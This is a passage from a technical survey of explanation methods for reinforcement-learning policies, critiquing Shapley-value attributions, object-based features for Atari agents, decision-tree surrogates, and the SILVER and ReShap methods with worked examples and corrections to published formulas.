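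Kumar and colleagues' next objection applies even when all features are independent. The axiom they call additivity, part of the linearity axiom, makes good sense for a model that adds separate contributions but much less for one that multiplies them. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$ and both inputs average zero. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 100$, each input gets a credit of 50, but raising $x_1$ by 1 would add 100 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 1 would add only 1. A defender can answer that equal credit is fair because setting either input to its average would reduce the output to zero. Both calculations are correct, so the analyst has to decide whether the question is about removing an input or changing it slightly.

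Kumar and colleagues also point out that a positive credit doesn't mean a larger value would raise the output. In their example, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at $x = 1$ is 2, so the credit is 2. But the function peaks at $x = 1$, so a larger value would lower the output. The credit compares the output with its average and contains no information about the slope.

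### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a general result. It rests on the following premises:

1. The method is complete, meaning that the credits add up to the output minus the average output.
2. The method is linear in a specific sense. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.
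3. The possible models include networks flexible enough to do one thing near the state in question and something else further away.
4. Some of the reference data lies outside that neighbourhood.
5. The analyst judges the network's local behaviour from the credits at that one state.

Under these conditions, a test based on the credits cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing. If its sensitivity is the chance of detecting a certain behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, both in the worst case over the possible models, then

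$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A weighted coin that lands on "present" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit.

An input can get the same Shapley credit in several networks whose scores respond to it differently. Suppose a braking network's only input is distance, which is uniform between 0 and 40 metres. One network always outputs 10. A second network's score rises steadily from 0 at 0 metres to 20 at 20 metres, then falls steadily back to 0 at 40 metres. A third network's score falls steadily from 20 to 0 over the first 20 metres, then rises steadily back to 20 at 40 metres. The credit for distance is the score minus its average, which is 10 for all three networks. All three scores equal 10 at 10 metres, so distance gets zero credit there in each case. Yet at that point the first score is flat, the second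 is rising and the third is falling.

SHAP with the marginal rule satisfies the first two premises. The conditional rule violates the second when features are correlated, because it gives credit to a duplicate that contributes nothing to the sum. The argument still applies to the conditional rule when features are independent, because the two rules are then the same.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in trained networks, although these were prediction models and not policies. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 examples per network. SHAP was close to random guessing both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Simpler local methods, such as taking the gradient, could do better on tabular data, but on images every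 method was about as good as guessing.

The fifth premise is easier for an analyst with query access to reject, because the analyst does not have to judge a network from one set of credits. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model many times, which for the three networks above means trying 9 and 11 metres. The problem also does not arise for linear models, or for questions about infinitesimally small changes, which a gradient can answer. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) instead rejects the first premise, dropping completeness but keeping linearity. It starts from very simple functions whose explanations seem clear and combines those explanations for larger models.

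### Relevant features with zero credit

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued since 2023 that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly even when they are independent. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists several forms of the problem: an irrelevant feature can get credit, it can get more credit than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get none. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs.

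Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the state to explain, both inputs equal 1. The average output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 given the first input, 1.25 given the second and 1 given both. The first input adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its credit averages to zero. The second input's credit is 0.25. But the first input alone guarantees the output, and changing the second has no effect.

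The argument depends on what "relevant" means. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They require a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in this sense. The example correctly shows that Shapley values can violate this requirement.

However, the definition covers only one prediction at a time. When the first input is 0, the second changes the output from −0.5 to 1.5, so the model depends on the second input in some cases. Its credit of 0.25 reflects that dependence, unlike the conditional credit for the duplicate sensor. With independent features, an input that never affects the output always gets zero credit.

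That reply doesn't address the problem with the first input, which determines the output in this state but gets zero credit, much as distance did for the braking policy at 28 metres and 16 m/s.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that such examples are more than toys, because they are numerous and misleading scores must occur for arbitrarily many classifiers. Létoffé and colleagues later extended the counterexamples to continuous functions whose output cannot change abruptly. These results show that misleading scores are possible in many kinds of model, but not how often they occur in trained policies.

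### Corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the problem entirely to the characteristic function. The Shapley formula can stay, it argues, if the payoff changes from an average output to a guarantee:

$$f(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } C \text{ guarantees the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No distribution is needed to fill in the absent features, because a set of features has to guarantee the output for every possible value of the others. In the two-input example, the first input gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops related scores that are positive for every relevant feature and zero for every irrelevant one.

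For the braking policy at 10 metres and 15 m/s, the first sensor reading and the speed together guarantee braking, but neither does alone. If the analyst considers every combination of readings that the network accepts, these two inputs each get a Shapley value of 0.5 and the second sensor gets 0. These values correctly reflect the relevance of each input.

Checking a guarantee over every combination generally requires the network's weights, so for complex models Létoffé and colleagues check it only on a sample, such as the training data. In recorded driving the sensors always agree, so the second sensor together with the speed also appears to guarantee braking. The corrected scores become 0.167 for each sensor and 0.667 for speed, which gives the ignored sensor credit again. If the readings are so precise that no other recorded state has the same distance or the same speed, each feature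 appears to guarantee the action by itself and gets one third. An analyst would have to round the readings, or query the network on new combinations, to make the scores meaningful.

Létoffé and colleagues compared their program, nuSHAP, with the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets. They measured how well the programs' rankings agreed on the top five features, with 1 for a perfect match. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs' results, which fits the larger datasets better than the small ones. We can't tell from this comparison which ranking is better unless we accept their definition of relevance. nuSHAP was slower on several small problems and faster on the larger ones, taking 49 seconds per digit image compared with 281 for SHAP.

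The corrected scores contain less information than ordinary Shapley values about where the action boundaries are. When every combination of readings is allowed, the braking policy's scores are 0.5 for the first sensor, 0.5 for speed and 0 for the second sensor in every state where distance and speed are strictly inside their ranges. The scores are the same 1 centimetre from the boundary as 20 metres away, and they don't change when the car crosses it.

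## From pixels to named perceptual features

The braking policy receives distance and speed as numbers, so its trees and Shapley values are automatically about distance and speed. Many networks receive images instead, such as the four stacked, downscaled greyscale frames that Atari-playing networks usually get. An analyst can fit a tree to those pixels or divide credit among them, but will learn little about the input boundary from the results.

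### Why pixels make poor features

Suppose a game's screen has 105 rows and 80 columns and is dark except for a one-pixel ball. The ball is equally likely to be anywhere, and the network moves left when the ball is in the left half. If the ball's column is a feature, a tree needs one test. If the features are pixels, each test can only check whether one pixel is lit. A tree that is always right then needs up to 4,200 tests in a row, because it may have to check every pixel in one half to rule that half out. CART would have trouble choosing even the first test, because every option lowers the impurity only from 0.5 to 0.49994.

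Shapley values do at least single out the ball's pixel. When the ball is in the left half, the conditional rule gives that pixel almost all of the 0.5 credit available. But if another network moved left when the ball was in the top half, the credits for the two networks would be almost identical for a ball in the top left corner, so you can't tell from the credits whether the column or the row matters. The marginal rule also produces screens with two balls or none, because it fills in pixels from other frames.

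Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how strongly it affects the network's output, also leave a person to interpret what the highlighted pixels represent. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. One popular claim is about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Researchers interpreted bright pixels around a tunnel through the wall as a sign that agents learn to aim at it. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, however, the highlight on the tunnel faded for shifts in one direction and grew stronger for shifts in the other.

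### Where the names come from

To get named features, an analyst has to translate every frame into a list of quantities such as the ball's column and row. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) describes two ways to do this for Atari games. One uses hand-written rules about colour and position. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the score digits are the same orange, so the rules tell them apart by where on the screen they can appear. The other method reads the game's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what the bytes meant, Delfosse and colleagues tracked objects with the colour rules, looked for bytes that changed along with them, and altered bytes to see what moved. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than applying the rules, and it doesn't lose objects that overlap.

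The game's memory can also contain information that isn't on the screen, though. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, and the memory method lists them even in frames where they are invisible. A surrogate given those positions might match the network's action using information the network didn't have, unless an earlier frame in the network's input showed the ghost. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch. Its object lists include only what is on the screen and leave out internal quantities such as respawn counters.

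A real car has no game memory to read, so the analyst would probably need a trained object detector to get features from its camera. The OCAtari paper compares memory reading with SPACE and SPOC, two methods that learn to find objects without labels. It uses the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. On seven games, SPACE averaged 31%, SPOC 77% and memory reading 94%. In Tennis the scores were 4%, 40% and 99%. Atari objects can be just a few pixels across, so detectors may well do better on a road. But the surrogate is trained on the detector's output, including its mistakes. If a detector misses the ball in one frame out of five, the ball will repeatedly disappear in the tree's training data.

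Some useful features describe a situation rather than an object. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player might explain a move by saying that the character is on a ladder or next to a skull. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) ask users for a list of such yes-or-no concepts and train a classifier for each. Its input can be the game state or the activations in the network's hidden layers. If the classifier can detect the concept from the activations, they contain information about it, but the network's action may still not depend on that information.

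A concept bottleneck makes it much clearer which concepts a policy's action depends on. The network first computes a layer of named concept scores, then chooses its action from those scores alone. The method requires training a new network, so it can't explain an existing one.

In most of these methods, a person has to write the list of features. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) tries to automate this step with models that connect images and text. Letting a network compress each image into a few numbers takes the least work, but the numbers have no names. The Atari trees of Qian and colleagues test features called F1 to F16, so a reader can't tell what a threshold on F7 means in the game.

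### Sprites as features

Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, give an early example of the whole method, from pixels to a tested surrogate. They studied networks trained with Rainbow, a deep Q-learning algorithm, on 13 Atari games. Their program finds sprites, the small pictures that make up a game's characters and objects, without human help:

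1. Shrink the frame from 210 by 160 pixels to 105 by 80.
2. Treat the most common colour as the background.
3. From each remaining pixel, collect all the connected pixels of the same colour. Each group is a sprite.
4. Record the sprite's position, and subtract its position at the previous step to get its velocity.

When several sprites look the same, like the aliens in Space Invaders, the program sorts them by position.

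The program assumes that each sprite is a single connected patch of one colour. It therefore splits a two-coloured character into parts and merges touching objects of the same colour. In Breakout the ball and the paddle share a colour, so when they touch, the program records a new ball-and-paddle sprite. Sieusahai and Guzdial call this an oddity, but someone who knows the game can easily recognise the merged sprite.

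They also prove that the translation is a bijection, which means that the frame can be rebuilt from its sprite list. The proof needs a small repair because the program skips background pixels, so the same sprites on a black background and on a blue one produce the same list. Adding the background colour to the list would preserve all the information in the shrunken frame.

Because the translation is a bijection, a tree's errors can't be blamed on lost information. But a bijection can still produce terrible features, as giving every possible frame a serial number would. The proof also doesn't show that the network uses these features. The network might respond to a patch of pixels covering half of one sprite and the edge of another. Nor does the proof apply to the network's own input if that is the usual small grey image. If two sprites differ only in colour and both colours turn into the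 same grey, the tree can distinguish them but the network can't.

Sieusahai and Guzdial recorded 25 episodes per game, starting them with 0 to 24 idle steps so that they would differ. They fitted a decision tree to the network's actions and measured its accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest. They then tested trees on five new episodes with 25 to 29 idle steps. They also ran both tests with sticky actions, where the game ignores the network's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action. In those tests, the tree also used the previous action as a feature.

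The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which they swapped important features. All figures are percentages.

| Game | Cross-validation | Cross-validation, sticky | New episodes | New episodes, sticky | Action changed after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 82.4 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
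| Boxing | 74.1 | 77.6 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Seaquest | 93.2 | 66.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Qbert | 97.5 | 91.8 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 74.1 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 88.1 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 78.0 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 73.9 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 79.6 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 54.8 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 84.6 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 46.8 |
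| Asterix | 95.7 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Average | 90.5 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 81.7 | 71.9 |

Without sticky actions, the trees did better on new episodes than in cross-validation in eight of the 13 games, the opposite of what one would expect. This is probably because Atari games are largely deterministic, so an episode that begins one idle step later can closely repeat one from the training data. Space Invaders fits this explanation, since accuracy on new episodes was 99.5% without sticky actions and 65.3% with them. The two Asterix results are both 95.7% with the same error margins, so one may be a copying mistake.

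Boxing and Demon Attack have more complicated sprites that break the program's assumptions. In Boxing, a moving fist keeps changing the sprite's shape. Sieusahai and Guzdial suggest that the poor result on new episodes is also due to the lack of a feature for one boxer's position relative to the other. If the policy depends on the distance between them, a tree that tests each boxer's position separately needs a staircase of tests, as the braking trees did for $d = 2v$.

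### The swap test

To check whether their surrogates relied on the same features as the network, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered the features that mattered most to a surrogate and looked at whether the network's action changed. They used an ensemble of 100 trees here instead of a single tree, because it gave them more splits to search and a prediction that changes by degrees. For each state, they did the following:

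1. Rank the sprites by the largest Shapley value among their features, and select the top 10%.
2. Use the splits in each of the 100 trees to divide the recorded states into eight groups, and draw one state from each group.
3. Copy the selected sprites' values from each of these 800 states into the original state.
4. Keep the altered version that most reduces the ensemble's confidence in its original prediction.
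5. Give that version to the network and record its action.

The 200 altered states came from the episode with 24 idle steps, which was also a training episode. The alterations were chosen without querying the network. On average across the games, the network changed its action in 72% of cases.

Each change of action proves that at least one of the swapped features is relevant to the network on the range that includes the altered frames. It is much less clear that the surrogate found the features that matter most, because Sieusahai and Guzdial report no control in which they swapped sprites at random. The average of 72% would be impressive if random swaps changed the action 10% of the time, but would mean almost nothing if they changed it 70% of the time. They also counted every change of action, even to one the ensemble did not predict.

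The ensemble passed the test, while the single tree is the one a person would read. Sieusahai and Guzdial note that the two were about equally accurate. But surrogates with equal accuracy can rank features differently, as the two four-leaf braking trees did, so the ensemble's result may not apply to the single tree.

The swap results don't closely follow the tree's accuracy. In Asterix, the tree matched 95.7% of the network's actions, but the network changed its action in only 40.6% of the altered states. In Boxing, the tree matched only 74.1%, but the network changed its action in 86% of the altered states. The Asterix tree may have relied on the wrong sprites, or the Asterix network may rarely change its action whichever sprites move. A random-swap control would have helped distinguish these explanations.

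### Regions of a camera image

*On Explainability of Reinforcement Learning-Based Machine Learning Agents* (2025) uses parts of the image as features instead of individual objects. Its agent searches a three-dimensional simulation for a platform to jump onto to collect a gold cylinder. The method divides the camera image into up to nine regions named after compass points, then uses the simulator's label for each pixel to measure how much of each region is platform, cylinder, ground or sky. This gives at most 36 features, compared with 2,304 pixels in the smallest images.

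The measurement gives more weight to pixels that Grad-CAM highlights. Grad-CAM uses gradients to mark the areas of an image that most influence a chosen output, so the analyst needs access to the network's internals as well as its outputs. According to the paper's abstract, CART trees built on these features matched the network's decisions 94.5% to 96.8% of the time. In the detailed results, the best accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 98.4% for one network design and from 92.2% to 96.8% for the other, depending on image resolution.

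The trees are readable. In one, the agent jumps when the platform takes up enough of the bottom region and little ground is visible there. But the accuracy test was easy, because each of 1,000 consecutive frames was tested on a tree trained on the other 999, which usually included almost identical frames from just before and after it.

Grad-CAM also contributed little. Giving every pixel equal weight lowered accuracy by only about one or two percentage points, and even that gap may overstate Grad-CAM's contribution, because the paper compares the best of 24 Grad-CAM settings with a single equal-weight version. The features also discard much of what Grad-CAM measures. The weighted shares within each region add up to 1 unless the map is blank there, so a region that barely influenced the network can have the same feature values as one that dominated the decision.

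### When the real cue is not on the list

A surrogate can use only the features in its vocabulary, the list that the analyst supplies. Suppose the braking network now receives a camera image that includes a warning lamp on the dashboard. The lamp lights up whenever $d < 2v$. The network brakes whenever the lamp is lit and ignores the road. An analyst whose list contains only distance and speed could fit the same 50-leaf tree as before, with the same 99% agreement.

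Shapley values computed for the features on that list would be just as misleading. At 10 metres and 15 m/s, the conditional rule gives distance and speed 0.25 each, the same as for the policy that used them. The credits have to add up to the full change in the probability of braking, so the lamp's share goes to the features on the list. The mistake becomes serious if the bulb fails, because the car then never brakes. If the analyst adds the lamp to the list and can switch it on and off in the image, the marginal rule gives the lamp 0.5 and distance and speed zero.

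Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that a surrogate can match a model perfectly while using entirely different features, if the features are correlated. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes networks much like the one with the lamp. The researchers added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, encoding an expert network's chosen action, then trained new networks to copy the expert. Saliency maps clearly distinguished these networks from others trained with random hints. A surrogate limited to the ball and paddle might not distinguish them, because the hints encode the expert's actions, which depend on the ball and paddle.

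Networks also find such cues without help. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded them for moving horizontally through the level. Saliency maps highlighted the score and timer display, which changes as the agent progresses. An agent that received only this display still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues blacked out the display during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Agents trained with the display visible had therefore probably relied on it to some extent. A surrogate that had Sonic's position but not the timer would probably test the position instead, since the two increase together.

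The evidence from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, is more direct because Atrey and colleagues edited the displayed score while a trained network was playing. Resetting the score or replacing it with random numbers reduced the agent's reward, typically because it died earlier, so the network's actions evidently depended on the displayed score. Sieusahai and Guzdial's program would put the digits on the list automatically, since they are coloured shapes. OCAtari has a setting that removes the score and the number of lives, which a good player shouldn't need, but an analyst who used it could not discover from the surrogate that this network depends on the score.

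### Cues that never vary, and cues that vary independently

Surrogates miss some cues because those cues never vary in the recordings. The ball in Pong always looks the same, so testing its colour or shape would not improve a tree's predictions, even if the network needs both to recognise the ball. JAXtari lets researchers redraw a game's objects without changing how the game works. In tests on 15 games, Delfosse and colleagues found that such changes were enough to make pixel-based agents fail on several of them. A surrogate that receives only positions would predict the same actions as before, so it would no longer match the network as closely as it did on normal frames.

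Fixed scenery causes a similar problem. OCAtari doesn't list the walls of the Ms. Pac-Man maze as objects. A tree can still learn to turn at a wall by testing the player's position, but a reader would see only a threshold at a certain column, with no sign of the wall.

A missing cue that varies independently of every feature on the list lowers the surrogate's accuracy. Suppose the braking network uses distance and speed, but also brakes whenever the road looks wet, which happens in 10% of frames. If the car would otherwise continue in half of all frames, the wet road changes the action in 5% of them. No tree of any size that uses only distance and speed can match more than 95% of the network's decisions. An analyst who sees agreement level off at 95% has reason to look for a missing feature, although the tree doesn't show what it is.

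Sreedharan and colleagues' method can sometimes detect that a list of concepts is incomplete. To explain why an action would fail in a given state, it looks for a concept that the action requires. It starts with all the concepts that are absent from that state, samples other states where the action works, and crosses off any concept that is absent there too. If no concept survives, the program reports that the list is incomplete. However, a stand-in for the missing concept can survive if it is present in every sampled state where the action works. The method explains the rules of the task, such as why walking into a skull fails, rather than which inputs a network used. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that high-level concepts may not be enough to approximate those rules in more complex environments.

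An analyst can check a policy in a similar way by looking for two inputs with the same named features but different actions. If the network always gives the same action for the same input, one such pair proves that something is missing from the list of features. Recorded frames rarely match exactly, so it is better to create the pair, for example by keeping all the listed objects in place and changing the background or the score. The edit must be consistent across all four input frames. If an edit moves the ball in only one of them, the input shows a motion that can't happen in the game.

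The alternative is to restrict the network's input to the named features from the start. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, mask everything except the relevant objects before the image reaches the network. Their agents performed at least as well as ordinary pixel-based agents and coped better with unfamiliar changes to the games. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) goes further and trains agents directly on object lists from the JAXtari games.

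Training a new network on object lists solves the vocabulary problem for that network, because the listed features are its only inputs. But findings about it may not apply to a network trained on pixels. In the JAXtari experiments, agents trained on object lists had noticeably different learning curves from agents trained on images of the same games.

For an existing pixel network, a longer list of features is less likely to omit the one the network uses, but it also gives the tree more correlated features to choose instead. In Pong, the opponent's paddle tends to follow the ball, so if the list includes both, CART can use either to predict the same action. As with the two distance sensors, the analyst has to move the ball and the paddle separately to find out which one the network responds to.

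## Boundaries computed from Shapley values

A decision tree gives thresholds, though sometimes on the wrong input. Shapley values assign credit to inputs without giving thresholds, but Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, try to derive action boundaries from these credits. Their method, now called SILVER (for "Shapley value-based interpretable policy via explanation regression"), produces a short formula whose sign determines the action.

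### From credits to a formula

Li and colleagues tested the method on cart-pole, where the two actions push the cart left or right. They trained networks with three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and did the following for each:

1. Run the network for 100 episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Compute every feature's Shapley value in each state, using the conditional rule. Together, a state's values form its Shapley vector.
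3. Group the vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ group averages, or centroids. The number of groups equals the number of actions.
4. For each pair of groups, find a point between the two centroids.
5. Look up the recorded state that has this Shapley vector. The program stores each state with its vector, which avoids having to invert the Shapley formula.
6. Fit a linear formula to the states found this way.

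In the resulting formulas, $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise.

| Network | SILVER's formula |
|---|---|
| DQN | $f = -0.5x - 0.687v - 1.09\theta - \omega - 0.018$ |
| PPO | $f = -0.193x - 0.523v - \theta - \omega + 0.0014$ |
| A2C | $f = -0.4875x - 0.9811v - 1.09\theta - \omega$ |

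The signs make sense. If the pole leans right and is falling further, $\theta$ and $\omega$ are positive, so $f$ tends to be negative and the cart moves right to get back under the pole. All three formulas earned the maximum return of 500 in a 10-episode test.

Li and colleagues also tried mountain car, where the features are the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$. The formulas from PPO and A2C earned more reward than the networks did, and the one from DQN earned slightly less. All three varied less between episodes than the networks did.

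Two of the printed formulas are hard to reconcile with these results. The A2C formula makes the car accelerate left when $0.003x - v - 0.12$ is positive. In the standard version of the task, $x$ runs from −1.2 to 0.6 and $v$ from −0.07 to 0.07, so this expression never rises above −0.048. The PPO formula, $0.35x - v - 0.3$, never rises above −0.02. Under either formula, the car would always accelerate right, which doesn't get it out of the valley. Perhaps the features were on a different scale, or the formulas contain misprints. The DQN formula, $0.013x - v + 0.0033$, works on the standard scale, where it makes the car accelerate roughly in the direction it is already moving.

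### The search for boundary points

For centroids $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, Li and colleagues define the boundary point as the $X$ that minimises

$$\|X-\mu_i\|^2 - \|X-\mu_j\|^2 = -2X\cdot(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \|\mu_i\|^2 - \|\mu_j\|^2.$$

The squared terms in $X$ cancel, which leaves a linear expression with no minimum. It keeps falling as $X$ moves past $\mu_i$ and away from $\mu_j$. If the search covers only the recorded vectors, the expression has a minimum, but it is at the vector on cluster $i$'s side that is farthest from the boundary.

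They almost certainly meant the absolute value of this difference, which is zero wherever $X$ is equally far from both centroids. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) include the absolute value in their version of the algorithm and search only the recorded vectors.

The algorithm as written also finds too few boundary points for cart-pole. The two actions make one pair, so it finds a single point, but determining a linear boundary in four features takes at least four. The plots show several boundary points, so the program must have kept more than one per pair, but Li and colleagues don't give a rule for choosing them.

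The weight on the last feature is exactly −1 in all six formulas. This suggests that the regression predicted that feature from the others, for example the pole's angular velocity from the other three. If the points were scattered, predicting the angle instead would generally have given a different boundary.

### Does the surface say more than the action?

Li and colleagues argue from the efficiency axiom that a boundary must exist among the Shapley vectors. If $\pi(s)$ is the number of the action taken and $\bar a$ is its average over the visited states, a state's credits add up to $\pi(s) - \bar a$. With the actions numbered 0 and 1, the sum is $-\bar a$ in every state with action 0 and $1 - \bar a$ in every state with action 1. The surface halfway between them is therefore

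$$\sum_i \phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2} - \bar a.$$

The paper gives $\bar a + \tfrac{1}{2}$ instead, with the wrong sign on $\bar a$. For the braking policy, let 1 mean brake and 0 mean continue. The policy brakes in half of all states, so the Shapley values sum to 0.5 when it brakes and −0.5 when it continues, and the correct surface is at 0. The printed constant would put the surface at 1, with every state on the same side. With actions numbered 0 and 1, the printed surface separates them only if the policy takes action 1 in less than a quarter of states. The error shouldn't affect the experiments, because the algorithm uses the centroids and not this constant.

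The analyst still learns nothing new from the corrected surface, because a state lies above it exactly when the policy takes action 1, and the analyst can already look up the action. Distance also cannot identify the states where the policy is close to switching actions, because every state is equally far from the surface. Li and colleagues prove this equal distance and treat it as a foundation for the method.

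The individual credits don't solve this problem. In the earlier example, the braking policy's credits for distance and speed are both 0.25 at 10 metres and 15 m/s, which is far from the boundary, and also at 19 metres and 10.5 m/s, which is close to it. A lookup by Shapley vector therefore returns the same result for both states.

With enough data, k-means can separate the braking policy's two actions perfectly, with centroids at (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25). The absolute difference between the squared distances to the two centroids is then exactly 0.5 for every state, so every recorded state is an equally good boundary point. In a finite sample, small errors in the centroids would break the tie, and the search would tend to choose states where distance and speed are both near zero or both near their maximum. Those states are close to the line $d = 2v$ only because the line runs into the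 corners of the range.

The method makes more sense for a policy that outputs action probabilities, such as one trained with PPO or A2C. If the analyst uses the probability of one action as the payoff, the Shapley values add up to that probability minus its average, and states where the policy doesn't clearly favor one action can fall between the clusters. But the analyst can find those states from the probabilities alone, without computing Shapley values.

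The analyst can also query the network repeatedly, using a midpoint search like the one for the braking distance, between any two recorded states with different actions. This soon finds a place where the network's action changes, although some of the states in between may be impossible in the real environment.

SILVER also can't distinguish inputs that always have the same value. The conditional rule gives the car's unused second distance sensor as much credit as the first. The final regression can't correct this, because the two readings are the same in every recorded state.

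### Many formulas balance a pole

A perfect cart-pole score is weak evidence that a formula matches the network's boundary, because very different formulas can balance the pole. In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues trained new cart-pole agents and fitted linear rules to the agents' actions in recorded states. Over 100 episodes, these rules performed about as well as SILVER's. The table compares them with the oblique rule that Engelhardt and colleagues found for the same task. Each rule's weights are divided by its weight on angular velocity, so only their proportions matter.

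| Rule | Position | Velocity | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVER, DQN | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1 |
| SILVER, PPO | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1 |
| SILVER, A2C | 0.49 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1 |
| ReShap, DQN | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.52 | 1 |
| ReShap, PPO | 0.15 | 0.94 | 6.52 | 1 |
| ReShap, A2C | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 3.23 | −0.12 | 12.60 | 1 |

These rules can choose opposite actions. When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging back at 0.1 radians per second, SILVER's PPO rule pushes left and ReShap's pushes right. The rules came from different PPO networks, so this may reflect a real difference between the networks' boundaries. But if someone had swapped the two formulas by mistake, the returns would probably not have shown it.

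In the version Li and colleagues wrote for a 2025 workshop at the AI conference AAAI, the experiments compare only returns. Comparing the formula's actions with the network's in the same states would be a much better test.

### Labels from the network

Qian, Nguyen and colleagues extended SILVER to Atari games in October 2025. With more than two actions, a state can lie near several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action it represents. They therefore look up the state for each boundary point and query the network for its action there. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs and so 36 labelled points. Road Runner has 18 actions and 153 points. They then fit three kinds of surrogate to the labelled points:

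- a decision tree
- a linear regression, which predicts the action's number
- a logistic regression, which computes a score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities.

Querying the network ensures that each label is the network's own action, but it doesn't bring the points any closer to a boundary, because the search still uses distances between Shapley vectors. Since the points are recorded states, the network could have labelled every other recorded state just as easily.

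The clusters also don't correspond neatly to actions. The logistic regression for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man includes only actions 5 to 8. If the agent never took the other five actions, some of the nine clusters must share an action, and a point between two such clusters may not be near a change of action. If it did take them, the 36 points include none of the states where it did.

A tree fitted to only 36 points can look more precise than it is. This agent's tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. CART programs usually place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, and with so few points the gaps between values can be wide. Feature 12 ranges from about 6,700 to 29,400 in the first ten points alone.

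The surrogates' returns were again a poor guide to how well they matched the network. In Road Runner, the tree for the DQN agent earned a higher return than the network but took the same action in only 54.7% of states. In Ms. Pac-Man, the logistic regression for the PPO agent agreed with the network in 82.9% of states but earned a low return.

### ReShap drops the boundary points

In *ReShap*, Qian and colleagues stopped selecting boundary points and instead fitted the same three kinds of surrogate to every state the network visits, paired with the action it takes there. They still computed Shapley values, but only to describe which features influence the network, not to fit the surrogates.

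ReShap is therefore ordinary distillation with a chart of Shapley values alongside. This is an improvement because the surrogates learn from far more of the network's behaviour. One leaf of the new Ms. Pac-Man tree contains 76,141 states, and the network takes the same action in 99.7% of them. But the training states come only from the network's own episodes, so the surrogates, unlike those trained with DAgger, get no examples of how the network would recover from their mistakes.

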